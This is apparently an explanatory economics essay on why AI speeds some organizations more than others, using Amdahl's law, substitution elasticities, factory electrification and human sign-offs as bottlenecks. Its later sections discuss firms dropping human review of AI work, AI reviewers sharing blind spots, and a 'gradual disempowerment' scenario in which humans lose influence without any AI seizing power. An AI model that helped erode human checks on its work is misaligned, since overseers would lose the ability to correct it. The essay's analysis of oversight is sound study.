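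Software researchers can often find out within minutes whether something works. Mythos Preview could make training code 52 times as fast because it could change the code, run it, time it and try again. Suppose a hospital wants to improve how it discharges patients, and judges each new routine by how many patients return within 30 days. Testing twelve versions one after another would take about a year, even if AI wrote each version in a minute. The hospital could test several at once on different wards, but each group would need enough patients, and the hospital has a limited number.

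A laboratory can also buy more of what it lacks. Chips are expensive, but they all work the same way, and a company can use them the day they arrive. A hospital short of nurses has to hire people with years of training, often from another hospital that is also short of them. A ministry whose minister must personally approve certain decisions can't hire a second minister to share that work.

Anthropic could decide on its own to have an AI reviewer read every code change, but a hospital can't waive the requirement for a licensed prescriber, and a ministry that must by law consult the public for 60 days has to ask the legislature to change that. Mistakes in surgery are also harder to undo than mistakes in code, where an engineer can restore the previous version, so it makes sense for hospitals to check more before they act.

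The value of extra output also differs. More code can become more product, but eight times as many pages of medical notes would mostly give doctors more to read. If a doctor spends a quarter of the day on notes and AI makes them instant, she can see at most a third more patients, and only if the hospital has the rooms and nurses for them. An administrator who measured the gain in pages instead of patients would greatly overstate it.

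Some work in hospitals and ministries resembles software research. A hospital's billing office can check claims against written rules, and a ministry's statisticians can test their code as easily as anyone else. AI might speed up these departments about as much as it has sped up Anthropic's engineers, but have little effect on how long patients wait for surgery.

A ministry may have more to gain than a laboratory in one respect, though. An old ministry may have many layers of approval that it could remove, with or without AI, while Anthropic, founded in 2021, has had little time to build them up.

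## Do organizations and technology find ways around bottlenecks over time?

Organizations can shorten steps that Amdahl's formula treats as fixed, as when a ministry removes a layer of approval. Optimists about AI expect many such changes, so they doubt that today's steps are a good guide to how fast organizations will work in ten years. An organization can also use a faster tool for bigger jobs, run steps in parallel, or rebuild its methods around the tool. Customers can move to a competitor without the slow step, and inventors can try to speed up the step itself.

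### Bigger jobs in the same time

In 1988 researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on a computer with 1,024 processors. The programs spent 0.4 to 0.8 percent of their time on sequential work. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of about 110 to 200 for such programs, but Gustafson reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

The researchers got these results by making the problems bigger. Gustafson observed that people with a more powerful machine refine the grid of a simulation or add time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The sequential parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow. He therefore held the running time constant and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. His colleague E. Barsis suggested this formula:

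scaled speedup = s′ + p′ × N

Here s′ is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine, p′ is the rest, and N is the number of processors.

In the 60-day product change, suppose the team still spends 15 days on analysis and drafting after AI makes that work ten times faster. Then s′ is 0.75, p′ is 0.25, and the scaled speedup is 0.75 + 0.25 × 10, or 3.25. The team now finishes in 60 days a change that would have taken 195 days without AI. Amdahl's figure of 1.29 is also correct for the same AI system, but it applies to a team that does the old amount of analysis and finishes early. With the bigger job, cycle time and throughput stay the same, and the whole gain is in the quality of the change.

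Shi (1996) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical. If the enlarged problem behind the speedup of 1,021 had run on one processor, sequential work would have taken only about 0.0003 percent of the running time. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 1,021. Gustafson's results are therefore consistent with the formula, but they contradict the assumption that the sequential share stays the same when the machine improves.

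The value of the extra work is less clear. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the same month as Gustafson's article, warned against confusing more work with a bigger problem, since the work often grows faster than the problem. Halving the grid spacing in a three-dimensional simulation takes eight times as many points and usually twice as many time steps. At that rate, a thousand times as much computing makes the grid less than six times finer. Product design has similar diminishing returns. By the same arithmetic as for a laboratory's ideas, the best of ten designs is worth about 91 out of 100 on average, and the best of a hundred about 99.

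Gustafson's argument also depends on the slow part staying the same size, which is less likely in an office than in a computer. Approvers may have to read the additional analysis. If the extra reading makes the 25 days of sign-offs a fifth longer, the product change takes 65 days, longer than before the firm had AI.

Taking on a bigger job makes most sense when the deadline is fixed. A finance ministry that presents its budget every March gains nothing by finishing in January, but it could use the extra time to test the budget against more economic forecasts.

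### Tests during sign-offs

After AI speeds up drafting, the product change takes 46.5 days. Running the physical tests at the same time as the sign-offs cuts that to 26.5 days without speeding up any other step.

If the approvers then refuse the change, the firm has wasted 20 days of rig time and six person-days of labor. Suppose they refuse one change in five. With the old order, only approved changes reach the rig, so a firm with one rig completes three in 60 days. With the new order, refused changes also take up the rig, and the firm completes an average of 2.4. Labor per completed change rises from 11.6 to 13.1 person-days, because the firm also spends labor testing changes that it never makes. The new order therefore shortens cycle time but lowers throughput and raises labor cost.

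If the firm has spare rigs, testing before approval can still be worthwhile. Suppose a day's delay costs the firm $5,000 and a test costs $50,000. Finishing 20 days sooner is then worth $100,000, so testing early saves money on average unless the approvers refuse more than two-thirds of the changes. Governments took a similar risk in 2020 when they paid to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines before trials had shown which ones worked.

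Approvers may also ask for alterations. If the firm has to retest the altered product from the beginning, that change still takes at least 46.5 days. If this happens to one change in five and the approvers accept the rest, the average is about 30.5 days.

Some steps can't overlap. An approver who wants to see the test results has to wait for them, and a hospital can't start a drug trial until its ethics committee approves it. Early testing can also weaken the approval step, since refusing a change is harder once the firm has spent $50,000 on it.

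### Factories that kept their shafts

Sometimes a new tool is not much use until a firm changes its whole method. The economic historian Paul David made the electrification of factories the best-known example. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, the coal fires had to burn even if only one machine needed to run. Some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and were often disappointed by how little they saved.

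David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how factories then adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a section of shafting for several machines. Firms often added these motors to their existing equipment. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, factories could be lighter, single-story buildings. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts, and rearrange one department without stopping the others.

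According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the full shift from shafts and belts to motors on individual machines took from 1880 to 1930. David, as quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, attributes the delay to the fact that owners still had working factories designed for steam or water power, and replacing them wasn't profitable.

The change had a large effect when it came. Electricity's share of the power used in US manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over those ten years, manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew by more than 5 percent a year, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Growth was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 industry groups.

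David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. Power from regional utilities had become much cheaper, and firms were investing heavily in new plants. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to prices, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor better. Henry Ford's assembly methods also spread in those years. It is hard to say how much unit drive would have achieved alone.

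A firm that uses AI for drafting but keeps its 45 days of sign-offs and tests is much like the owner who replaced only the steam engine. Its disappointing results don't show what a firm designed around AI could do. But the example also supports the pessimists, because rebuilding took decades and helped some activities far more than others. Over the 1920s, productivity rose by 76 percent in manufacturing, 22 percent in the private domestic economy as a whole and 14 percent on farms.

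Reorganizing an office should be quicker than rebuilding a factory, since changing an approval procedure requires no construction. But a procedure doesn't wear out and force its owner to choose a replacement, as a steam engine eventually does, so it can continue for as long as nobody objects to it.

### More time, more substitution

Factory owners could substitute more in the long run than in the short run, so their elasticity of substitution, σ, rose with time. This also applies to smaller decisions. A manufacturer that can't find test engineers this month has to wait, but over five years it can design products from parts that have already passed testing.

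In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) measured this effect for capital and labor in US manufacturing. They followed plants through censuses five years apart and estimated how much their mix of capital and labor changed when wages rose. The elasticity was 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run, an increase of more than half but still far below 1.

They also considered that high wages encourage inventors to find ways to save labor. In their model of this, if the elasticity is below 1 before the new inventions, it ends up between that value and 1. Invention reduces the effect of scarce labor but doesn't reverse it, so labor's share of income still rises when labor becomes scarcer.

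### Customers who go elsewhere

An industry can adapt even if none of its firms do. If one manufacturer needs 25 days of sign-offs and another needs three, customers in a hurry will choose the faster one, and the average product will spend less time in sign-offs. Oberfield and Raval's main result combines this kind of shift between plants with the changes inside them:

σ of the industry = (1 − χ) × σ of the plants + χ × ε

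- χ (chi) measures how much the plants differ in their mix of capital and labor. It is 0 if they are all alike, and 1 if some use only capital and the others only labor.
- ε (epsilon) measures how readily customers switch between plants when prices change.

In 1987, the plants' elasticity was about 0.43, χ averaged 0.1, and the figure for customers' switching, adjusted for spending on materials, was 2.9. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68, which matches their average for industries that year. Across all their estimates, the elasticity is 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Shifts between plants account for roughly a third of the total.

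The higher the elasticity, the more output can rise when one of two equally important tasks becomes unlimited and the other stays the same:

| σ | Where Oberfield and Raval found this value | Most that output can rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.21 | Individual plants, short run | 1.2-fold |
| 0.34 | Individual plants, long run | 1.4-fold |
| 0.5 | All manufacturing, low estimate | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | All manufacturing, high estimate | 5-fold |
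| 1 | None of their main estimates | no limit |

These values are for capital and labor, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks is lower. Even so, the table partly supports both sides. Time and competition can raise the ceiling several-fold, but the ceiling remains as long as σ is below 1.

In principle, shifts between firms could remove the bottleneck. Oberfield and Raval cite the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed in 1955 that an economy can have an elasticity of 1 even if no single producer can substitute at all. This requires producers to differ in a particular way. With the 1987 figures, χ would have to be 0.23 for the industry's elasticity to reach 1. Oberfield and Raval calculate that for χ to reach even 0.2, the ratio of capital to labor costs would have had to vary more than three times as widely between plants as it did.

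New companies built around AI may differ from old ones more than factories differed from each other in 1987, which would make competition more powerful. But competition helps only if some firm can do without the slow step. If the law requires every drug company to run the same trials, customers can't switch to one that skips them. A court or a ministry usually has no competitor. Competition also doesn't rescue the slow firm, which loses its customers. A firm that gains business by dropping a useful check may lose that business when its products start to fail.

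### Inventions aimed at the slow step

Growth models such as Jones and Tonetti's already include much of this adaptation but still predict decades of moderate growth if AI follows past patterns. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) lists reasons to think the model leaves out what is new about AI.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas come from a single stock that raises productivity across all tasks. In reality, a task that holds up everything else offers inventors the largest reward, so more research should go there. Jones and Tonetti could reply that inventors had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, the period their data covers. An incentive also doesn't make a problem solvable. Drug companies would have paid a great deal at any time in the past 50 years for a way to learn a drug's long-term effects in a week.

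Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input beside people and ordinary machines. Companies could increase their number by investing, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labor. This changes the forecast only if digital workers can do the tasks that hold back growth, so it is mainly a claim about the speed of automation. At the pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past, it takes about 41 years to automate half of the remaining human tasks, compared with about four years at ten times that pace.

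Coey also argues that people often use AI to do a task better instead of handing it over. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines replace people within a task but don't help them with it. If AI helps a test engineer find faults twice as quickly, testing speeds up even though a person still does it. Coey adds that AI may change how research works, for example by helping scientists choose better experiments, so parameters from the last 40 years may no longer hold. These suggestions are reasonable, but they don't yet produce a rival forecast, and Coey acknowledges that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

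Critics who expect robots to match human workers by about 2030 go further and argue that the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once no essential task needs a person. Things like energy would still limit growth.

### If AI can do every essential task

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, works out what would happen in that case. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, with some finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

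He divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Output can't keep growing forever unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. He suggests that hospitality, crafts and even the work of judges might be supplementary.

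Restrepo proves that under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. If AI did only some of the bottleneck work, the output of that work would become plentiful while the rest stayed scarce. At some point it would be worth using computing power on the scarce work too, even if AI did it inefficiently.

Suppose a product needs one unit of easy work and one unit of hard work, and 100 people can each do one unit of either kind in a year. AI uses one unit of computing power to do a unit of easy work and ten to do a unit of hard work.

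| Computing power | Products a year if AI can do only the easy work | Products a year if AI can do both | People's share of the hard work if AI can do both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 9,182 | 1% |

The 100 people do the same hard work throughout, but they matter less as computing power grows. Once AI does some of the hard work, they add as much to output as another 1,000 units of computing power would. This is a large contribution when there are 1,000 units in total and a trivial one when there are 100,000. Restrepo's title refers to this result. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his future economy it would make little difference.

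The table also shows that output depends on when AI learns to do the hard work. If AI can do it from the beginning, output grows steadily with computing power. If AI learns it only once computing power reaches 10,000 units, output stays at 100 for years and then jumps tenfold. Before the jump, someone who studied only the data could reasonably conclude that the bottleneck was permanent.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question its assumptions. Some work is valuable because a person does it. People watch athletes partly for the human struggle, for example, so no amount of computing power would replace them. But they don't think this seriously undermines Restrepo's result, since the economy can probably keep growing with the same number of athletes. Scarce materials such as rare earths are a bigger problem. Restrepo's main model includes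 only labor and computing power, and a shortage of some other input could stop growth.

They also doubt that the change would be quick, because a task that AI can do may still be cheaper for a person to do. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They add that chip performance per dollar is improving more slowly than it used to.

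One of their examples is out of date. They argued that some abilities might take vastly more computing power, citing the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI then scored 16 percent and people averaged 62 percent. AI scores on the test have since risen far above 16 percent. This doesn't refute their argument about costs, but it shows the risk of using AI's current weaknesses to predict which bottlenecks will last.

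### A human share that shrinks but never disappears

Restrepo's result requires AI to learn every kind of bottleneck work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that progress could accelerate without this, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. His model covers AI research with a fixed number of researchers and chips. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, but some always remain for people. If h is the share that only people can do, the most that AI can multiply research output follows the growth-model formula for freed resources that move:

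ceiling = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

There is always a bottleneck, but it keeps moving, and the ceiling on output rises as the share of tasks that people do (h) falls. If h is a tenth, output can rise tenfold at σ = 0 and about 370-fold at Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61. If h falls to a twentieth, these ceilings rise to 20-fold and about 2,200-fold.

A high ceiling doesn't help a laboratory that lacks the computing power to reach it. When AI learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more of them. Tadepalli therefore also requires efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, to improve quickly. Progress keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. He expresses each as a return that has to exceed 1:

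| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

He estimated capability from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. If research tasks have a similar spread, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60 percent of the work that remained for people. The human share then probably shrinks fast enough, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations.

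Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent reflects the spread of published estimates and isn't the probability of runaway progress. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out the computing power needed to train models and run experiments. A shortage of computing power for either could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold.

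Few organizations have work that shrinks in this way. AI may learn to complete longer and longer research tasks, but a better model doesn't shorten a 60-day notice period.

### The next constraint

Defenders of the weak-link view can accept most of these examples. Their reply is that removing one constraint exposes the next, as a series of improvements to the product change shows:

| Improvement, added to those above it | Total time | Speedup so far | What sets the pace now |
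| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI drafts ten times faster | 46.5 days | 1.29 | Sign-offs, then tests |
| Tests run during sign-offs | 26.5 days | 2.26 | Sign-offs |
| Sign-offs take 3 days, without waiting | 21.5 days | 2.79 | Tests |
| Simulation cuts tests to 5 days | 6.5 days | 9.23 | Tests |

The last improvement makes the process 3.3 times faster, more than the other three combined. If the firm had made it first, the change would have taken 45 days instead of 60, a speedup of only 1.33. Until the tests get shorter, the firm can't speed up the process more than threefold, even if everything else takes no time. If the simulation is still ten years away, it therefore matters little whether the firm fixes its sign-offs this year or next.

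A new constraint can be one that nobody noticed while other steps were slower. Researchers finished the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in record time, but a key meeting of the FDA's advisers took place almost a month after the results came out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have contributed to the delay. The notice period would hardly matter if the trial took five years.

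History also fits the weak-link view. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines took over most of the remaining human tasks in US private business between 1950 and 2023, and the result was ordinary growth of about 2 percent a year. People who expect AI to produce much faster growth therefore need to show that it will remove constraints faster than earlier machines did, or remove the last one.

### Facts and time spans

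Part of this dispute is only about how far ahead to look. A factory owner who installed a motor in 1900 and saved little money could correctly conclude that it had done little for his factory, even though David was right that larger gains came in the 1920s. Jones and Tonetti agree with Restrepo that growth would no longer depend on human labor if machines could do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario describes the decades before machines can do so, while most of Restrepo's results describe what happens afterwards. In the product change, someone planning next year's launches should expect a speedup of about 1.29, while someone designing a new factory should look closely at the figure of 9.23.

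Other disagreements are about facts, and a longer time span won't settle them. Restrepo's result fails over any time span if laws or customers require a person for some essential task, or if growth depends on a material that nobody can replace. The elasticity between tasks is also a matter of fact. If it is below 1 even after decades of adjustment, the remaining tasks limit output for as long as they stay scarce.

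The disagreement about robots seems to be about timing, and it is factual because the two sides give different dates for the same event. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario is wrong about the pace of automation if robots can rewire old buildings and look after confused patients at a reasonable cost by the early 2030s, and the critics are wrong about it if robots still can't do these things by 2040.

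## What happens to human approval when it becomes the slowest step?

Once the manufacturer in the earlier example drafts with AI and runs its tests during the sign-offs, the sign-offs are the slowest step, at 25 days. Unless a law requires a sign-off, the firm can decide how long it takes, which it can't do with a physical test. It can shorten the sign-off, require it for only some changes, hand it to an AI system, or drop it. Each option saves time but usually leads to more errors.

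### Ways to change a sign-off

Take the reviewer from the queueing example, who can check 10 items a week and receives 9.5, so that an item comes back after an average of two weeks, or ten working days. Suppose one item in ten contains a serious error and the reviewer finds 70 percent of those errors. With other invented figures for the alternatives, the same queueing formula gives:

| Approach | Assumption | Average time per item | Serious errors that get through, per 100 items |
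| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review of everything | Finds 70% of errors | 10 days | 3 |
| Quicker review of everything | Takes half as long, finds 50% | Half a day | 5 |
| Full review of a random half | Finds 70% in that half | Half a day | 6.5 |
| Full review of the riskiest half | That half contains 80% of errors | Half a day | 4.4 |
| AI review only | Finds 60% | Minutes | 4 |
| AI review, then full human review | They miss errors independently | 10 days | 1.2 |
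| No review | – | None | 10 |

Shortening a review doesn't always make it worse. The aerospace company in McManus's manual removed most of the signatures it required and had less rework afterwards, presumably because many signatures had added nothing. Asking the same person to read twice as fast is riskier than removing signatures like these.

Tax offices rely on sampling and audit only a small share of returns. A random sample also measures quality. If a careful reviewer checks 100 random items and finds no serious errors, the true rate of such errors is probably below 3 percent. But sampling is a poor way to catch rare disasters, because a reviewer who checks one item in ten will miss a single catastrophic item nine times out of ten.

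If an organization delegates only the review to AI, work still has to wait for a person's approval. For example, Anthropic's Code Review tool checks a code change in about 20 minutes on average, according to logdew's *Claude Code's AI Code Review and Karpathy's autoresearch* (2026). A person still makes the final decision, though they may find less to correct.

Dropping a sign-off makes sense when an action is easy to undo. For example, a company might let staff spend up to $500 without asking and check the totals each month. In the table, a full review prevents seven serious errors per 100 items and delays each item by ten days. If each day of delay costs $100 per item, the delays cost $100,000 in total. The review is then worth it only if a serious error costs more than about $14,000, even before counting the reviewer's pay.

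When a reviewer is this close to capacity, exempting even a few items from review also cuts delays a lot. If the firm exempts only the safest tenth, the average time across all items falls from ten days to about three, and hardly any more errors get through.

### What a reviewer adds

These calculations depend on how many errors a reviewer finds, and organizations seldom measure that. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that little data exists on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They recommend that AI companies look back at how well their oversight worked.

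At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and reports that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the website of its chatbot.

Those bugs had already got past skilled engineers, so the test measures what AI adds to the existing checks. Suppose engineers catch 80 of every 100 bugs. Adding an AI reviewer that finds a third of the remaining 20 would leave about 13 to reach users. The test doesn't show how many of the 80 the AI would find by itself, so a company can't use it to decide whether to replace the engineers with AI. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of false alarms, each of which takes up some of an engineer's time.

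A randomized trial at Yale suggests that people can also waste good AI work. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online platform, after screening out about 90 percent of applicants. The participants did professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, with one of 13 AI models or with none. A task took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an experienced professional graded the result at 5 or more out of 7.

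On analytical tasks that needed no outside tools, the grades were:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
| --- | --- |
| A person without AI | 3.5 |
| A weaker AI model alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| A person with a weaker model | About 4.3 |
| A strong AI model alone | 5–6, and above 6 for the best |
| A person with a strong model | About 4.3 |

When AI worked alone, its work was graded about half a point higher for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it, but when a person used the AI, the grade stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they had. Each year of progress in the models still cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Merali concludes that people can improve only work that is slightly better than their own, and that they bring much better work down towards their own level.

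Fuqua (2026) argues in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* that reviewers in large organizations remove unfamiliar structure, soften direct judgments and add caveats until the work looks like what they are used to.

That may well happen, but the trial didn't test it. Participants did the tasks themselves with a chatbot's help, and nobody asked them to approve a finished draft. They could also use the chatbot as little as they liked. If a third of them had submitted the answers of a model that scores 6 and the rest had ignored it, the average would also have been about 4.35, without anyone making good work worse. (This can't be the whole story, because people with weaker models did better than either the people or the models alone.)

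The bonus makes the result more puzzling, because someone with one of the best models could usually have doubled their pay by copying its answer. Participants probably couldn't tell how good the answers were, or they asked the chatbot for only part of the task. If they couldn't tell, approvers may have the same problem, and someone who can't recognize good work is unlikely to recognize bad work reliably.

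A better test of sign-offs would give reviewers finished drafts, some with planted errors, and record which ones they approve. It would also have to measure rare, serious errors, because most sign-offs exist to stop them and an average grade hardly reflects them. Merali's trial also used short tasks and gave the chatbots little access to other software.

### When checking costs more than making

As AI makes work cheaper to produce, checking makes up more of the cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human capacity to verify AI's work will therefore become the main limit on growth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) They compare two costs for each task:

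cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

- H measures how complex the task is and how hard it is to capture in data.
- K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a firm's private knowledge.
- w is the pay of an expert who can check the work, and S is her experience.
- t is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right.

If computing power doubles, the cost to automate a task falls by half, but the cost to verify it stays the same. The cost to verify covers the whole time until the result is known, not just the hours spent checking, because the expert remains answerable until then. A compiler finds some coding errors in milliseconds, while a startup investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good.

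More experienced experts check faster but charge more. An expert with twice the experience takes half the time, so if she charges three times as much per hour, verification costs 50 percent more. Catalini and colleagues call this a possible "verification cost disease", after Baumol.

A firm also has a limit on what it will pay for a check. The two costs together sort tasks into four groups:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
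| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone" | "Runaway Risk Zone" |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

Under Amdahl's law, a slow check holds up everything else. Catalini and colleagues expect that firms will often skip the check instead, which would lead to more hidden errors rather than longer cycle times.

Whether a firm skips a check depends on who pays for the errors. Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 insurance claims a month, 2 percent of them go badly wrong, and each of those does $10,000 of harm. A human check costs $50 and catches 80 percent of the bad cases, so it prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $160, of harm. A firm that pays for all the harm will check every claim. If customers bear 90 percent of the harm, a check saves the firm only $16, so the firm will skip it. Skipping all the checks saves the firm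 $50,000 a month in checking costs but raises total harm by $160,000. The firm must bear more than about 31 percent of the harm for checking to save it money.

AI can do some of the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 40 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, 16 percent of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 40 percent get past both, and the second reviewer gives people false confidence without catching anything more.

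The supply of human experts could shrink too, as in the example of the law firm that automates its junior lawyers' work. Experts' corrections also become training data for the AI that might replace them, which gives the experts a reason to withhold their best judgment.

The model is a useful warning but probably too pessimistic in two respects. It assumes that unverified AI work uses resources and produces nothing of value. But at the software company that He and colleagues studied, reverts did not become more common even though many more changes merged without human review. The cost to verify can also fall without more experts. Engineers could check the rewrite of Bun largely with existing tests, and Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend investing in monitoring tools and in simulations where people can practice. Their formulas are assumptions, and nobody has yet estimated how fast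 either cost is changing.

### What a signature is for

An approval can have value beyond the errors it catches, so it can be worth keeping even if AI catches more errors than the approver does.

Some approvals exist to make a particular person answerable, since nobody can sue an AI reviewer or take away its license. Catalini and colleagues expect doctors and engineers to earn more of their pay by spot-checking AI's work and guaranteeing it with their reputation and money. But a person can accept responsibility without approving every case. A bank's head of lending can sign a rule that grants all small loans meeting certain conditions, and answer for the thousands of loans that follow. Each loan then takes seconds, while the rule gets a slow and careful review.

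Other approvals express consent. A patient has to agree to an operation because it is her body, however good AI's medical judgment becomes. People can consent in advance within limits. For example, a customer can authorize automatic payments up to a certain amount, so each payment no longer has to wait for approval.

Approving work also keeps people informed about what their organization does. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. They warn that researchers who leave the hands-on work to AI may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. An executive who reads twenty proposals a week may notice that two departments are about to hire for the same job, even though each proposal is sound by itself. If she stops reading every proposal, she can keep some of this knowledge by reading summaries and random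 samples.

A reviewer who approves a change without reading it is still formally responsible for it, but learns nothing about it and catches no errors. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Some may have read the changes carefully and had no comments. But if they didn't read them, their approval is arguably worse than none, because colleagues will assume that somebody checked.

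### The pressure to remove people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight will probably lose out to companies that let AI decide. As AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, a human approver adds delay and may make the decision worse. Companies can also copy an AI system quickly, while training a human expert takes years. Most of the taxes and rules that apply to employees also don't apply to AI.

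This pressure depends on what customers pay for. In the product change, a firm that drafts with AI takes 46.5 days with sign-offs and 21.5 days without them, so customers in a hurry will prefer a competitor without sign-offs. But if each firm has only one test rig, dropping the sign-offs doesn't raise throughput. The pressure should therefore be strongest in fields such as securities trading, where seconds matter, and weaker where a physical step limits output.

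The pressure can also reinforce itself. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate. A few years later, fewer employees can judge the AI's work, which further weakens the case for keeping a human approver.

Their main worry is about society as a whole. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, that dependence would disappear, and humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Human sign-offs are a small part of that dependence. An official asked to sign an unlawful eviction order can refuse, but if the process is automated, no one is there to refuse.

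This conclusion goes far beyond current evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. AI development depends on courts, universities and power companies, so it might slow down if those institutions got worse. The narrower claim about competition is more plausible, because firms already remove slow steps to keep up with competitors.

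Liability counters this pressure by making firms pay for errors they could have caught. It works best when victims can trace the harm to the firm and the firm can afford to compensate them. A company with $1 million in assets can pay for at most 0.1 percent of the damage from a $1 billion accident, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it check enough. Governments can require such companies to carry insurance, which gives insurers a reason to demand checks.

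Regulation can remove the competitive disadvantage of human approval among domestic firms by requiring the same approval from all of them, but it can't do so against competitors abroad. It can also preserve approvals that no longer do any good, because inspectors can easily check for a signature but have little way of knowing whether the signer thought about the decision.

Customers may also pay more for guaranteed work. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become one of a company's best defenses against competitors once anyone can produce the work cheaply. This depends on customers being able to tell a thorough check from a superficial one. A promise to pay for errors is more convincing than a statement that a human was involved, because a firm that checks badly will lose money on the promise.

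AI can make oversight easier too. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents leave extensive logs, and that a company can monitor the agents continuously in a way employees would not accept. But they distinguish the ability to oversee from actual oversight, since a company with good tools may still skip checks to save time or money.

### Slow benefits and fast harms

If bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI, they might also delay its dangers. Jones at first found his growth simulations reassuring for this reason. In a June podcast from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he says he had expected the weak links to leave twenty or thirty years to prepare for powerful AI, but is now probably more worried than he was a year ago.

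In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even though they slow its benefits. Making a chain of twenty links much stronger requires improving all of them, but breaking one makes the whole chain useless. His examples are using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The CES formula from the growth models gives this asymmetry a size. Suppose output depends on 20 equally important tasks, σ is 0.3, and only one task changes:

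| Change in one task out of 20 | Change in total output |
| --- | --- |
| Increases without limit | +2.2% |
| Doubles | +1.8% |
| Falls by half | −7.6% |
| Falls to a tenth | −65% |
| Stops completely | −100% |

These figures assume that nothing else adjusts, which is reasonable for the first days after an attack but less so later. Banks keep backup copies of their records, and hospitals have generators. These backups are substitutes, so a well-prepared system is much less like a chain than Jones's example is. His argument applies best to systems that have no backup or take a long time to repair.

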